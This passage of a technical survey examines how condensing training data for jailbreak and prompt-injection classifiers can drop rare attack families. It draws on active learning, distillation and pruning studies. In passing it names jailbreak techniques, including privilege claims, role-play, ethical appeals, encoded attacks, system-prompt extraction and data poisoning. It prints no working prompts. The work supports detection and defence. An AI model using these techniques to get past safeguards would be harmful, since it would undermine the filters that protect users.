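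Hakimi and colleagues tested four active learning rules, each starting with 30 labels and adding 50 per round for ten rounds. All four performed about as well as random sampling, and none was reliably better, probably because the first filter had already removed the irrelevant comments, so a random sample was informative too. They caution that this may not apply to an unfiltered pool. In raw traffic, attacks may make up 1 percent or less, so a random sample would be almost entirely safe text.

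### Choosing a size from learning curves

A learning curve shows a classifier's score as the training set grows. The three GPT-5.2 columns above give a short curve for each model, and the curves differ. ModernGBERT gained 0.061 from the first increase and only 0.011 from the second, although the second multiplied the data by 6.5. For gbert-base, the second increase was still worth 0.023, while german-bert got worse. (The 3,800 comments had a higher share of hostile ones than the full pool, so the last step changes the mix as well as the size.) A team can't borrow another project's curve and has to draw its own, which takes four steps:

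1. Draw random training sets of increasing size, for instance 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 prompts, with each set containing the smaller ones. Repeat with several draws.
2. Train one classifier on each set.
3. Set each classifier's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of safe prompts, say 3 percent.
4. Measure recall separately for each attack family, on test data that the team set aside at the start.

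The next table shows why the fourth step is worth the effort. The recall figures are invented, and the sets have the same mix of prompts as the 100,000-prompt pool, which contains 100 prompts from the rare family.

| Training prompts | Rare-family prompts among them | Recall, other attacks | Recall, rare family | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 or 1 | 84% | 5% | 83.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 89% | 6% | 88.8% |
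| 2,000 | 2 | 91% | 9% | 90.8% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 92% | 16% | 91.8% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 92% | 30% | 91.8% |

If the team went by overall recall, it would stop at 4,000 prompts, when the classifier still misses five out of six attacks from the rare family. Doubling the set again would take 4,000 more labels and add only four prompts from that family. The team would do better to hold the rest of the set fixed and plot recall on the rare family alone, using 0, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 of its prompts. If recall levels off at 40, the training set needs about 40 prompts from that family, whatever its total size.

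These curves are noisy for small families. With 50 test prompts, a measured recall of 80 percent could be off by about 11 points in either direction, so a five-point difference between two sizes could easily be due to chance.

### Attacks that the first model confidently calls safe

No one can plot a learning curve for a family they don't know exists. Active learning is bad at finding unknown families because it selects examples with uncertain scores, and the model may confidently score a whole family as safe. If the first model gives every prompt in a rare family a 3 percent chance of being unsafe, a rule that selects scores near 50 percent never picks them. Google's loop would skip them too, because step 3 needs an example labelled unsafe next to one labelled safe, and all the examples around these prompts are labelled safe. The evaluation examples come from the same pairs, so the agreement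 score would not reveal the missed family either.

Schütze and colleagues first described this problem in text classification in 2006, according to *DEUCE* (2025), and it is usually called the missed cluster effect. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) cites later work showing that the effect also occurs within a rare class, where some parts are found and others are never queried, and that it does not show up in aggregate metrics. Newer pretrained models may help if their representations already separate the missing clusters, but a fine-tuned classifier may also confidently assign those clusters to the wrong class.

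In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on cheap labels from language models tended to be more confident in their errors than those trained on human labels. The share of errors with a confidence above 0.90 was 2 to 14 percent with human labels, 11 to 30 percent with GPT-5.2 labels, and 21 to 39 percent with Qwen3.5 labels. A team that trains its first model on cheap labels and then sends only the uncertain cases to experts will therefore see a smaller share of that model's mistakes than it would with human labels.

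**Random audits** don't depend on the model's confidence. Suppose the first model passes 62,000 of the 100,000 prompts as safe, including all 100 from the rare family. If experts read 1,000 of the passed prompts at random, they have an 80 percent chance of seeing at least one from the family. For a 95 percent chance, they have to read about 1,800. Even if they find no attacks in 1,000 prompts, up to about 0.3 percent of the passed prompts, or 186, could still be attacks.

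**Targeted search** can begin once an audit, an incident report or a published attack has supplied a first example. The team can look for prompts with a similar wrapper, or run a script that finds a particular encoding. *Active Data Discovery* (Kothawade, Ghosh and Chopra, 2022) addresses the harder case where the labelled data has no examples of the rare group. In experiments on images, it used one function that rewards examples unlike those already labelled and another that rewards similarity to a chosen set. A safety team could use the first until a reviewer spots a new kind of attack, then use the second to find more examples of it. Prompts found by searching belong in the training data, but the team can't use them to estimate how common that kind of attack is, because it deliberately looked for them.

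*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a mixed sampling strategy can gain over random sampling. OpenAI ran three kinds of sampling in parallel on production traffic: random samples, samples with a high score in some harm category, and samples with a score near 0.5. It started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, it scored 500,000 production samples, had about 2,000 labelled and retrained the model, then compared the results with purely random sampling. The last two columns of the table below convert the paper's percentages into expected counts.

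| Category | Share of random samples | Share of actively chosen samples | Per 2,000 labels, random | Per 2,000 labels, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 5 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% | fewer than 1 | 13 |

In each of the eight categories, the mixed strategy found 10 to 22 times as many unwanted examples as random sampling and improved the classifier more. The difference between the pools may explain why the TikTok result was different, since more than 96 percent of OpenAI's random samples were safe.

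But the model already scored all eight categories of harm. The experiment doesn't show whether the strategy would find an attack in an unfamiliar disguise that scores near zero in every category. Of the three kinds of sampling, only random sampling could be expected to reach it. The team's label audits could also miss such attacks. For each category, Markov and colleagues rechecked ten samples that annotators had marked as unwanted and ten that the model scored above 50 percent. This is an efficient way to check labels for rare categories, but it leaves out content that both the annotators and the model had passed.

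## Replacing the pool with a few synthetic examples

Dataset distillation replaces the pool with a usually very small set of synthetic examples, whereas every method so far keeps real prompts from the pool. Synthetic sets for text often have only 5 to 20 examples per class.

### The objective and a cheaper substitute

The problem has two levels. The inner level trains a model on the synthetic set $S$, and the outer level changes $S$ until the trained model does well on the real pool $D$. Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation*, write this for a single training step as

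$$\min_{S} \; \ell\big(D,\; \theta_0 - \eta \nabla \ell(S, \theta_0)\big)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights, $\eta$ for the step size and $\ell$ for the average loss. The second argument is the model after one step on $S$, and the formula scores that model on $D$.

Real training takes many steps, and the optimiser would have to work out how each change to $S$ affects all of them. This needs a lot of memory and becomes numerically unstable. Gradient matching is a cheaper substitute that only requires a step on $S$ to push the weights in the same direction as a step on $D$:

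$$\min_{S} \; 1 - \cos\big(\nabla \ell(S,\theta),\, \nabla \ell(D,\theta)\big)$$

Influence-based selection compares gradients too, but it uses them to rank existing examples, whereas here the program rewrites the examples.

Suppose a model has two weights, one for a feature of plain harmful requests and one for a feature of encoded attacks. The pool has three plain requests, with features (1, 0), for every encoded attack, with features (0, 1). With a squared-error loss and both weights at zero, a training step on the pool moves the weights in the direction (0.75, 0.25). A synthetic example that starts as a plain request moves them in the direction (1, 0), which is a distance of 0.051 from the pool's direction by the formula. Raising the example's second feature to 0.1 cuts the distance to 0.025, and raising it to one third cuts the distance to zero. The example then has features (1, 1/3),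 which no real prompt has, and it moves the weights in the same direction as three plain requests and one encoded attack together.

### Why text is difficult

An optimiser can't adjust a word in small steps the way it can adjust a pixel's brightness, so early methods for text optimised word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words. Some researchers then replaced each vector with the nearest real word, but this produced strings of unrelated words.

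These sets can work well with the model they were made for. In *DiLM*, Maekawa, Kosugi and colleagues (2024) tested one such method, TDD, on SST-2, a dataset of film review sentences labeled positive or negative. A model trained on five synthetic examples per class reached 89.6 percent accuracy, compared with 92.7 percent when trained on all 67,300 real ones. When they replaced each vector with the nearest real word, accuracy fell to 50.2 percent, no better than guessing. The vectors also don't work with a model that has different embeddings, so a team that changes its base model has to make a new set.

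### DiLM: training a language model to write the examples

Maekawa and colleagues avoided the problem by optimising the weights of a language model that writes the examples.

1. They trained a small GPT-2 model on the real data until it could write new examples of a requested class.
2. They had it write batches of examples and compared their gradients with those of real ones. The loss can't pass through finished words, so the team weighted each written example by the probability that GPT-2 gave it. Training then made GPT-2 more likely to write examples that improved the match.
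3. They generated 100 times as many examples as they needed, clustered them and kept the one at the centre of each cluster.

The table compares DiLM with random selection and with K-centres, which applies the clustering in step 3 to real examples. The scores are percentages, averaged over 100 trained BERT models. For QQP, each score is the mean of accuracy and F1.

| Dataset | Examples per class | Random | K-centres | DiLM | Full data |
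|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment (67,300) | 5 | 58.1 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 92.7 |
| | 10 | 64.3 | 75.9 | 76.3 | |
| | 20 | 70.3 | 79.8 | 80.3 | |
| QQP, duplicate questions (364,000) | 5 | 51.5 | 60.7 | 58.8 | 89.6 |
| | 10 | 56.0 | 60.9 | 62.2 | |
| | 20 | 59.1 | 62.6 | 64.4 | |
| MNLI, inference (393,000) | 5 | 35.6 | 36.2 | 39.7 | 86.7 |
| | 10 | 37.7 | 41.8 | 44.8 | |
| | 20 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 48.7 | |

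DiLM beats K-centres in eight of the nine comparisons, but never by more than 3.5 points. Even with 20 examples per class, it scores 12 to 38 points below training on the full data. Most of the improvement over random selection comes from choosing real examples well, which is much simpler than generating synthetic ones.

Unlike TDD, DiLM produces text, so its output works with other models. On SST-2, 20 DiLM examples per class brought a RoBERTa model to 78.1 percent accuracy, compared with 73.9 percent for K-centres.

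### The field since DiLM

Ogawa and colleagues' December 2025 review describes a field that is still immature. The largest model anyone had used to distil text had about 1.5 billion parameters. Most experiments involved simple classification, researchers rarely tested on the same datasets, and no one had published a real application with its total costs.

GradMM, one of the newer methods in that review, optimises embeddings but repeatedly replaces them with real words that are likely according to a language model. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) extended GradMM to unlabelled data. Condensing 50 real examples into five synthetic ones gave an average accuracy 10.2 points above the best selection rule at the same size.

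They also tried a mixed approach with labels, cutting 1,000 examples to 50 at random and then distilling those into five. Average accuracy over five sentiment and emotion datasets was 86.0 percent, compared with 73.4 percent when both cuts were random. They conclude that selection suits mild compression and distillation the last, extreme step. This is plausible, but random sampling was the only selection rule in this comparison. Random sampling also worked better than greedy k-centre as the first stage, but it would usually drop a rare attack before distillation began.

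The synthetic texts are readable but odd. One negative example for SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, describes a teacher giving "a long and boring and not interesting and clear lecture". A reviewer can confirm that the label fits but can't tell what the example contributes to training.

Vo, Nguyen and Gupta (2026), in *TAKE*, generate 5,000 candidates with a small language model and keep those that best cover a weighted version of the real data. With 20 examples per class, BERT reached 81.2 percent on SST-2 and 51.2 percent on MNLI, slightly above DiLM's published scores. With 120 examples of AG News, a set of 120,000 news items sorted by topic, it reached 89.8 percent, against 93.9 percent with all of them. (A second table in the paper gives 86.5 percent for what appears to be the same setting.)

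Other researchers have gone back to unreadable data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters directly on optimised embeddings and got results comparable with those from real text. The smallest Llama model scored 32.7 percent on a mathematics test before training, 33.0 after training on 50 real passages and 34.2 after training on 50 synthetic ones. Both sets had the same number of passages, so the experiment tests readability rather than condensing.

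No one appears to have published a case of distilling jailbreak, prompt-injection or toxicity data into a training set for a safety classifier. *UniDetox* (2025) comes closest. It used a language model to generate text to which an ordinary model assigns much higher probability than a model trained on toxic data does. Fine-tuning other models on this text made their output less toxic. Recognising toxic input is a different task, so everything below about attacks is inference from other kinds of data.

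### Twenty examples for thirty attack families

If a team lists 30 attack families and distils 20 examples for the class "unsafe", at least ten families have no example of their own. One example can provide the training signal for several families, as in the two-weight model, but a readable example would have to combine their techniques, for instance by putting an encoded request inside a role-play. The classifier might then learn to recognise the role-play and ignore the encoding.

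A larger synthetic set has room for every family, but gradient matching barely penalises leaving out a rare one. In the pool of 100,000 prompts, the other attacks outnumber the rare family by 399 to 1. If the two-weight model had this ratio, a synthetic set without the rare family would be only 0.000003 from a perfect match. Even if each rare attack had a gradient ten times as long, the distance would be 0.0003.

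This calculation covers a single moment in training. As the model learns the common attacks, their gradients shrink and the missed family accounts for more of the average gradient. DiLM compares gradients at many stages of training, so it should have a better chance of representing the family than GradMM, which compares them only at the starting weights.

Methods that generate candidates can lose the rare family earlier. To produce 20 unsafe examples, DiLM would use GPT-2 to write about 2,000 candidates. If GPT-2 reproduced the pool's mix perfectly, five would belong to the rare family. But a small language model may not be able to write a working cipher. Vo and colleagues count their generator's preference for fluent text as an advantage because it suppresses noisy examples, but it could also suppress attacks that look garbled.

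TAKE's weights add to the problem. The method sums the reciprocal of an example's gradient length over the training run, with early stages counting more:

$$\kappa_n = \sum_t \frac{k(t)}{I_{n,t}}$$

Here $I_{n,t}$ is the length of example $n$'s gradient at stage $t$, and $k(t)$ falls over time. The aim is to give mislabelled examples less influence. But if the model fits the rare family poorly and the gradients of that family's 100 prompts stay ten times as long as usual, those prompts count as only ten.

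### Small classes in image experiments

Researchers have measured this kind of loss directly on "long-tailed" image data, in which a few classes are large and most are small. In *Distilling Long-tailed Datasets*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed images from CIFAR-10 so that the largest class was 10 or 200 times the size of the smallest, then made synthetic sets with 50 images per class. The table gives percent accuracy on a test set with equally sized classes.

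| Method | Largest class 10 times the smallest | Largest class 200 times the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 51.9 | 49.9 |
| DC (gradient matching) | 37.4 | 33.3 |
| MTT (matches the path of the weights in training) | 62.0 | 23.9 |
| DATM (a later version of the same idea) | 66.7 | 40.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 70.5 | 62.3 |
| Full data | 76.7 | 62.1 |

At the higher imbalance, all three earlier methods in the table did worse than random selection. DATM's accuracy on the rarest class was close to zero, even though that class had as many synthetic images as any other. Reserving places for a rare class is therefore not enough if the synthetic examples contain little useful information.

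Zhao and colleagues found two causes. The model trained on the full data has weights that favour large classes, and matching those weights transfers this bias to the synthetic images. That model also supplies soft labels, which are probabilities across the classes instead of a single class, and its average confidence in the correct class was 0.97 for a large class but 0.38 for a small one.

The method fixes the first problem by imitating the imbalance in the training loss during matching, so the synthetic images don't have to reproduce it. For the second, it retrains only the final layer of the reference model on balanced data and takes the soft labels from that model. Duplicating images from small classes before distillation worked poorly when the imbalance was high.

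In *Rectifying Soft-Label Entangled Bias in Long-Tailed Dataset Distillation*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of images and labels and found that taking the labels from a model trained on imbalanced data did more damage than taking the images from one. Their correction leaves the images unchanged and adjusts the labels until average confidence is about equal across classes. It raised accuracy on small classes by up to 11.8 percent on a long-tailed version of ImageNet.

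For a safety classifier, a biased soft label could be worse than a missing example. If the reference model assigns an encoded attack a 30 percent probability of being unsafe, the synthetic version may train the classifier to treat such attacks as mostly safe. A definite "unsafe" label from a person avoids this.

The image fixes also require a class label for each example, but a safety classifier's rare attack families all belong to one large class, "unsafe". A team could treat each family as its own class during distillation and merge the labels afterwards, but only for families it has already tagged. Five examples for each of 30 families would make 150 synthetic unsafe examples, and the team could just as well pick 150 real ones.

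### When a synthetic set is worth using

For a budget of 1,000 prompts, I would choose real ones, because a reviewer can check their labels, trace them to their sources and relabel them when the policy changes. A reviewer can't do any of this with optimised embeddings, or even tell whether an attack family is present. Reviewers can check the label of a readable synthetic example, but it has no single source, and a strange one may be either a useful blend or a mistake.

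A company might accept these drawbacks for the sake of privacy, for example if it can't share its users' prompts with the team that trains the classifier. But synthetic text doesn't guarantee privacy. Maekawa and colleagues warn that DiLM may reproduce real examples its generator has memorised, and Vo and colleagues recommend screening the output for near-copies.

Distillation has its clearest advantage over selection when a classifier faces only a few kinds of attack and can train on no more than a few dozen examples, for instance because it has to retrain on a small device. Even then, the synthetic examples should be readable text, and the team should include a few real prompts from each rare attack family unchanged.

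## How rare attacks drop out of the condensed set

Some attack families disappear from a condensed set by chance, and others because the selection rule ranks their prompts badly. Chance losses are easier to predict because they depend only on the size of the family and the size of the cut.

### The odds in a random draw

If a team draws 1,000 of the 100,000 prompts at random, each prompt has a 99 percent chance of missing the cut. The chance that a whole family misses it is about

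$$P(\text{none}) = \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^m$$

where $n$ is the number of places, $N$ is the size of the pool and $m$ is the number of prompts in the family. For the rare family with 100 prompts, this is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent. The draw keeps exactly one of its prompts 37 percent of the time and two or more 26 percent of the time.

| Prompts in the family | Expected number among 1,000 | Chance that none is kept | Places needed for a 95% chance of keeping at least one |
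|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 25,900 |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 2,950 |
| 300 | 3 | 5% | 990 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% | 600 |

A real pool probably has more than one rare family. If it has 20 families of 100 prompts each, a random draw of 1,000 prompts misses about seven families on average, and the chance that it includes all 20 is roughly one in 9,000. The team would need to draw about 5,800 prompts for a 95 percent chance of keeping at least one from every family.

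One prompt from an attack family may not teach the classifier much. A random set needs about 8,900 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of including at least five from a given family of 100 prompts, and a set that large gives up most of the reduction the team wanted.

### Why the average barely moves

On test data with the same mix of prompts as the pool, missing every attack in the rare family lowers overall recall by at most 0.25 percentage points and accuracy by at most 0.1. A normal test can't detect a change that small. A test set of 5,000 prompts would contain about five from the rare family, and for a classifier that is 95 percent accurate, the margin of error would be about 0.6 points, six times the loss in accuracy. Even if seven families of this size drop out of the condensed set, accuracy falls by only 0.7 points, which a team might accept in exchange for a training set a hundred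 times smaller.

A small improvement on common attacks can also hide the loss of a rare attack family. If a team draws ten random sets and keeps the one with the best average score, its choice depends mostly on luck and performance on common prompts, so the chosen set is hardly more likely than the others to contain the rare family.

Better average performance can even require worse performance on a difficult group. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) shows this with a classifier that uses a single cutoff to sort numbers into two equally large classes. The numbers in one class are centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and those in the other are centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The cutoff with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8 percent of the compact class and 12.1 percent of the spread-out class, an average of about 8.5 percent. A cutoff that gives both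 classes the same error rate misclassifies 9.1 percent of each, which is better for the spread-out class but worse on average.

For this reason, researchers who study small groups report worst-class or worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the class or group where the model does worst.

### Selection rules that remove whole classes

Vysogorets and colleagues compared random selection with several rules for pruning image datasets. One rule, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images for which the model's confidence in the correct label varies most during training. It had arguably the best average accuracy for one network on CIFAR-100 and another on ImageNet, but its worst-class accuracy was very poor in both cases.

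CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each of its 100 classes. When Dynamic Uncertainty kept a tenth of the images, some classes had none left. Chance can't explain this, because a random tenth would contain about 50 images from each class. Dynamic Uncertainty had removed the most images from the classes that the model already found hard.

Small classes are often also hard to fit. In *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained network on a version of CIFAR-10 with some classes much smaller than others. They then removed the 20 percent of images with the highest EL2N scores, the ones the model fitted worst. This left 91 percent of the images in the majority class but only 58 percent in the minority class.

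This is direct evidence for a risk described earlier with coverage-centric selection (CCS), which begins by dropping the hardest examples. In CIFAR-10, the minority class lost images at more than four times the rate of the majority class. If the rare family lost prompts at the minority class's rate, it would shrink from 100 prompts to 58 before the main cut. Builders drop the hardest examples partly to remove bad data, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, found that quality filters do not reliably remove deliberately planted examples.

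Cutting some classes more than others can improve accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues forced three selection methods to keep the same share of every class in the standard, balanced CIFAR-10 dataset, accuracy fell. Harder classes seem to need more examples than easy ones, and unequal cuts do damage when they leave the harder classes with fewer.

*RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) makes a broader comparison, testing seven existing methods and a new one on six image datasets. The new method chooses a new subset for each pass through the data and includes more examples from classes with high losses. The table shows each method's average accuracy and then its worst-class accuracy, in percent, using a tenth of the data.

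| Dataset | Full data | CCS, one fixed tenth | A new random tenth in each pass | RCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 77.9 / 55.0 | 35.4 / 7.0 | 66.6 / 35.3 | 70.9 / 48.3 |
| ImageNet | 84.5 / 20.7 | 62.2 / 0.0 | 83.5 / 23.3 | 83.5 / 26.0 |
| CelebA, hair colour | 92.0 / 90.1 | 87.1 / 84.8 | 89.4 / 84.3 | 91.5 / 91.2 |
| iNaturalist | 83.6 / 69.7 | 79.7 / 56.6 | 70.3 / 0.7 | 83.0 / 68.5 |

On ImageNet, four of the eight methods had a worst-class accuracy of zero even when they kept half of the data, although their average accuracies were between 72 and 80 percent. This is less bad than it sounds, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes with only about 50 test images each, so the class scores are noisy and the lowest will always look bad. Even with the full data, the worst class had an accuracy of only 20.7 percent.

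The iNaturalist row is closer to the case of a rare attack. The dataset has more than 600,000 images in 13 broad classes, which range in size from 381 images to 196,613. The smallest class makes up about 0.06 percent of the data, compared with 0.1 percent for the rare family in the example pool. When each pass used a new random tenth of the data, the worst class fell from 69.7 percent to 0.7 percent, even though the model could see different images from that class each time.

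The average in this row also fell by 13 points, which a team would notice. But Hassan and colleagues weighted every class equally, so one failed class out of 13 can lower the average by more than five points. If the average were weighted by the number of images, failure on a class with 0.06 percent of the data would barely lower it.

RCAP and the random method in the table both need the full pool throughout training, so neither produces a condensed set in the sense used here. They save computing time but none of the work of labelling or checking examples. CCS keeps one fixed subset, so its results are a better guide to what happens when a team discards the rest of its data.

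### Families hidden inside one class

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew each image's class and could count how many images from each class remained. In safety data, all attack families share the single label "unsafe", so a team can balance its two classes perfectly and still lose a family.

For example, the team might fill its 1,000 places with 500 safe prompts and 500 attacks. The rare family would then get 1.25 places on average instead of one, and the chance that it gets none would fall from 37 to 28 percent. This small improvement comes from the larger share of attacks in the set, since the mix of families among them stays the same.

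*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines hidden groups of this kind in ten datasets. One of them, Waterbirds, has 4,795 images, which the model has to sort into waterbirds and landbirds. About 95 percent of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95 percent of the landbirds in front of land, so a model can classify most images correctly from the background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 training images.

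The researchers balanced the two classes in each selected set as far as the data allowed. With a random 60 percent of the images, average accuracy was 97.3 percent and worst-group accuracy was 67.3 percent. With a tenth of the images or less, average accuracy was still 95.3 percent, but worst-group accuracy fell to 44.7 percent.

Dharmasiri and colleagues' most relevant dataset for a safety classifier is CivilComments, about 269,000 online comments labelled toxic or neutral. Comments that mention a demographic group such as women, Muslims or black people are more often toxic, so a model may learn to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity. The comments fall into four groups, according to their label and whether they contain such a mention. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on subsets of different sizes. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group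 accuracy, in percent.

| Selection rule | 60% kept | 40% kept | 10% or less kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.1 / 72.4 | 88.8 / 77.4 | 77.3 / 66.6 |
| Highest EL2N | 92.1 / 55.4 | 84.3 / 63.0 | 11.1 / 7.2 |
| Spread evenly over EL2N bands | 92.0 / 53.7 | 91.8 / 51.7 | 19.1 / 15.9 |
| Closest to the median EL2N | 75.7 / 55.5 | 80.5 / 63.9 | 91.0 / 58.0 |
| Farthest from cluster centres | 90.0 / 69.4 | 87.7 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 42.4 |
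| Equal numbers from each group | 89.7 / 70.8 | 89.6 / 72.0 | 81.2 / 75.0 |

At each size, the rule with the highest average accuracy scored 9 to 26 points lower than random selection on the worst group. With 60 percent of the data, choosing the hardest comments raised average accuracy by 2 points but lowered accuracy on the worst group by 17, so a team that measured only the average would have seen an improvement.

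The model trained on the hardest comments was wrong about almost everything (last column), a more extreme case of the worse-than-chance result on QNLI.

The smallest of the four groups in CivilComments has 12,731 comments, nearly 5 percent of the data, so none is small enough to vanish. The experiment therefore shows that selection can harm one group much more than another even when the harmed group has plenty of examples available. In MultiNLI, the other text dataset in the study, the smallest group makes up 0.74 percent of the data. There, choosing the hardest examples lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points compared with random selection when 40 percent of the data remained, but raised it by 7.3 points when 60 percent remained.

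The effect also depends on the type of score. EL2N scores were clearly related to whether an example belonged to a group that contradicts the usual pattern, so selecting by them changed the mix of groups. Distances between embeddings were almost unrelated to group membership on CivilComments. In the image datasets where Dharmasiri and colleagues report the mix, sets selected by distance from cluster centres had nearly the same mix as random ones. Selecting by distance would therefore keep a rare attack about as often as random selection would. An encoded attack could be an exception, because its embedding may lie far from everything else in the pool.

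### From image classes to attack families

Most of this evidence comes from images, and the effects are unlikely to be the same size for prompts, but two of the findings should still apply. An average weighted by group size will hide a small group in any kind of data. A model also tends to fit rare examples poorly, so a rule that keeps the hardest examples will probably favour small attack families over large ones, while a rule that drops the hardest examples will probably remove the small families.

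Losing an attack family from a safety classifier's training data is less certain to cause a complete failure than losing a class from an image model's. An image model trained without any pictures of a class doesn't learn to predict that label, so its accuracy on the class is close to zero. A safety classifier can still label a jailbreak prompt "unsafe" without having trained on that technique, if the prompt resembles attacks in the training data.

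### What a missing family costs

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) measured how well a classifier detects a jailbreak family missing from its training data. They fine-tuned BERT to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, using about 1,480 English jailbreaks and nearly 14,000 ordinary prompts, then removed one family at a time from the training data and tested on that family. With all families in the training data, recall averaged 98.3 percent.

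| Family left out of training | Recall on it | Related families still in training |
|---|---|---|
| "Superior model", telling the chatbot it is a more powerful system | 100% | Other claims of special privileges |
| "Sudo mode", claiming administrator access | 100% | Other claims of special privileges |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 96% | Other claims of special privileges |
| Character role-play | 96% | Other kinds of pretending |
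| Ethical appeal, giving a moral reason to break the rules | 92% | None of the same type |

Recall was lowest for ethical appeals, which Hawkins and colleagues describe as the most distinct strategy in the data. They attribute the high recall on privilege claims to similar prompts that remained in the training data. Role-play differs slightly because it's the most common family, so leaving it out also left the smallest training set.

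The true losses are probably larger. People labelled only a few hundred jailbreaks by family, including ten ethical appeals, and the researchers labelled the rest with classifiers that were a little over 80 percent accurate. Some prompts from the missing family may therefore have stayed in the training data under another label. A prompt can also combine several techniques, such as a moral argument made by a fictional character.

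Similarity may also explain the results of Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. They built a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions over a series of messages. When they left each of four attack families out of training in turn, the detector caught 99.9 to 100 percent of the unseen attacks, missing at most roughly one of about 1,000 in each test, with no false positives.

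The part of the detector that Nayan and colleagues tested this way is a classifier that uses links between messages, not their text. A program links each message to the most similar earlier one in the session, and the classifier uses only the strength and arrangement of those links. An attacker who keeps rephrasing the same request produces a dense cluster of links, whatever the wording. The four families could therefore give the classifier nearly identical inputs even if a person would find their messages very different. Nayan and colleagues did not measure how similar the families were, so this explanation is an inference from the design.

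In their other tests, detection rates differed much more between families for a classifier that reads one message at a time. PromptGuard, a public model of that kind, caught 94 to 97 percent of the attacks from a family based on repeated paraphrasing but only about 35 percent of those from LeakAgent, a program that learns by trial and error to write extraction attempts. We don't know what PromptGuard's training data contained, so a missing family is only one possible reason. Nayan and colleagues' own single-message detector, used without the analysis of links, caught 69 percent of the attacks hidden in ordinary conversations.

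The training and test data differed even more in the SELFDEFEND experiment, where a classifier trained on English prompts missed most attacks in a multilingual set. These results suggest that the loss of recall depends on how closely the missing attack family resembles the remaining training data in the features the classifier uses. A new kind of role-play may lower recall by a few points, while a new language or cipher could eliminate most of it.

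If three families of 100 prompts closely resemble each other, they can represent one another almost as if they were a single family of 300, and a random draw of 1,000 has only a 5 percent chance of missing all three. An isolated family's 37 percent chance of being missed is a more serious risk, because no similar family can represent it.

Heavy condensing also removes more training data than the held-out experiments did. Hawkins and colleagues removed one family and kept all the others at full size. Cutting 100,000 prompts to 1,000 shrinks families by a factor of 100 on average, so the classifier has far fewer related examples to generalise from. Neither experiment tested removing a family from a training set that small.

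### Can a smaller set help small groups?

Pruning sometimes improves results for small or difficult groups, which is the main objection to the concern that it loses rare attacks. Common attacks are often repetitive, and removing most of the repeats gives the rare attacks that remain more influence during training.

Vysogorets and colleagues developed a method that keeps more images from classes on which a preliminary model makes more errors, choosing at random within each class. When they used it to remove half of CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy rose from 35.8 to 45.4 percent, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points. Training on the full data with extra weight on difficult classes raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points.

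But the improvement may depend on the model. Hassan and colleagues used a different network to test a class-aware method that they attribute to the same authors. With half of CIFAR-100, its worst-class accuracy was 54 percent, compared with 55 for the full data, while average accuracy fell by more than 8 points. On ImageNet, it was one of the four methods with a worst-class accuracy of zero.

RCAP's own results support the objection more strongly. On ImageNet, CelebA and Waterbirds, using RCAP to train on a tenth of the data in each pass gave higher worst-class accuracy than training on all of it. The gains on CelebA and Waterbirds were only about one point. Hassan and colleagues attribute them to better balance, since RCAP removes mostly majority-class images and keeps most or all of the minority class.

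Both methods use class labels to decide where to cut. A rule can sometimes help groups that nobody has labelled, but the results depend heavily on how much data is kept. In Waterbirds, keeping the 40 percent of images with the highest EL2N scores raised worst-group accuracy to 74.6 percent, compared with 58.2 percent for a random 40 percent. Images of birds against an unusual background tend to be hard to classify, so this rule keeps more of them. With a tenth of the data or less, the same rule reached only 31.9 percent, compared with 44.7 percent for random selection.

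Dharmasiri and colleagues report that selecting hard examples begins to help when about 10 percent of the data is kept for some datasets and 40 percent for others, including CivilComments. The 40 percent threshold may be too low for CivilComments, because the hardest-first rule was still 17 points behind random selection there with 60 percent of the data. A cut to 1 percent is far below the range in which the rule helped.

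When the groups were known, taking equal numbers from each as far as possible raised worst-group accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds sets from 44.7 to 89.0 percent and lowered average accuracy by only 3 points. When the researchers kept the same number of images from each group but chose the hardest ones instead of random ones, worst-group accuracy fell.

The same approach works for attacks if the team has tagged them. The team could keep all 100 prompts from the rare family and cut the other 39,900 attacks to 300, which would raise the family's share of the attacks from 0.25 to 25 percent. If the family is untagged, cutting all 40,000 attacks to 400 leaves an average of one prompt from the family.

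## Reserving places for rare attacks and writing new examples

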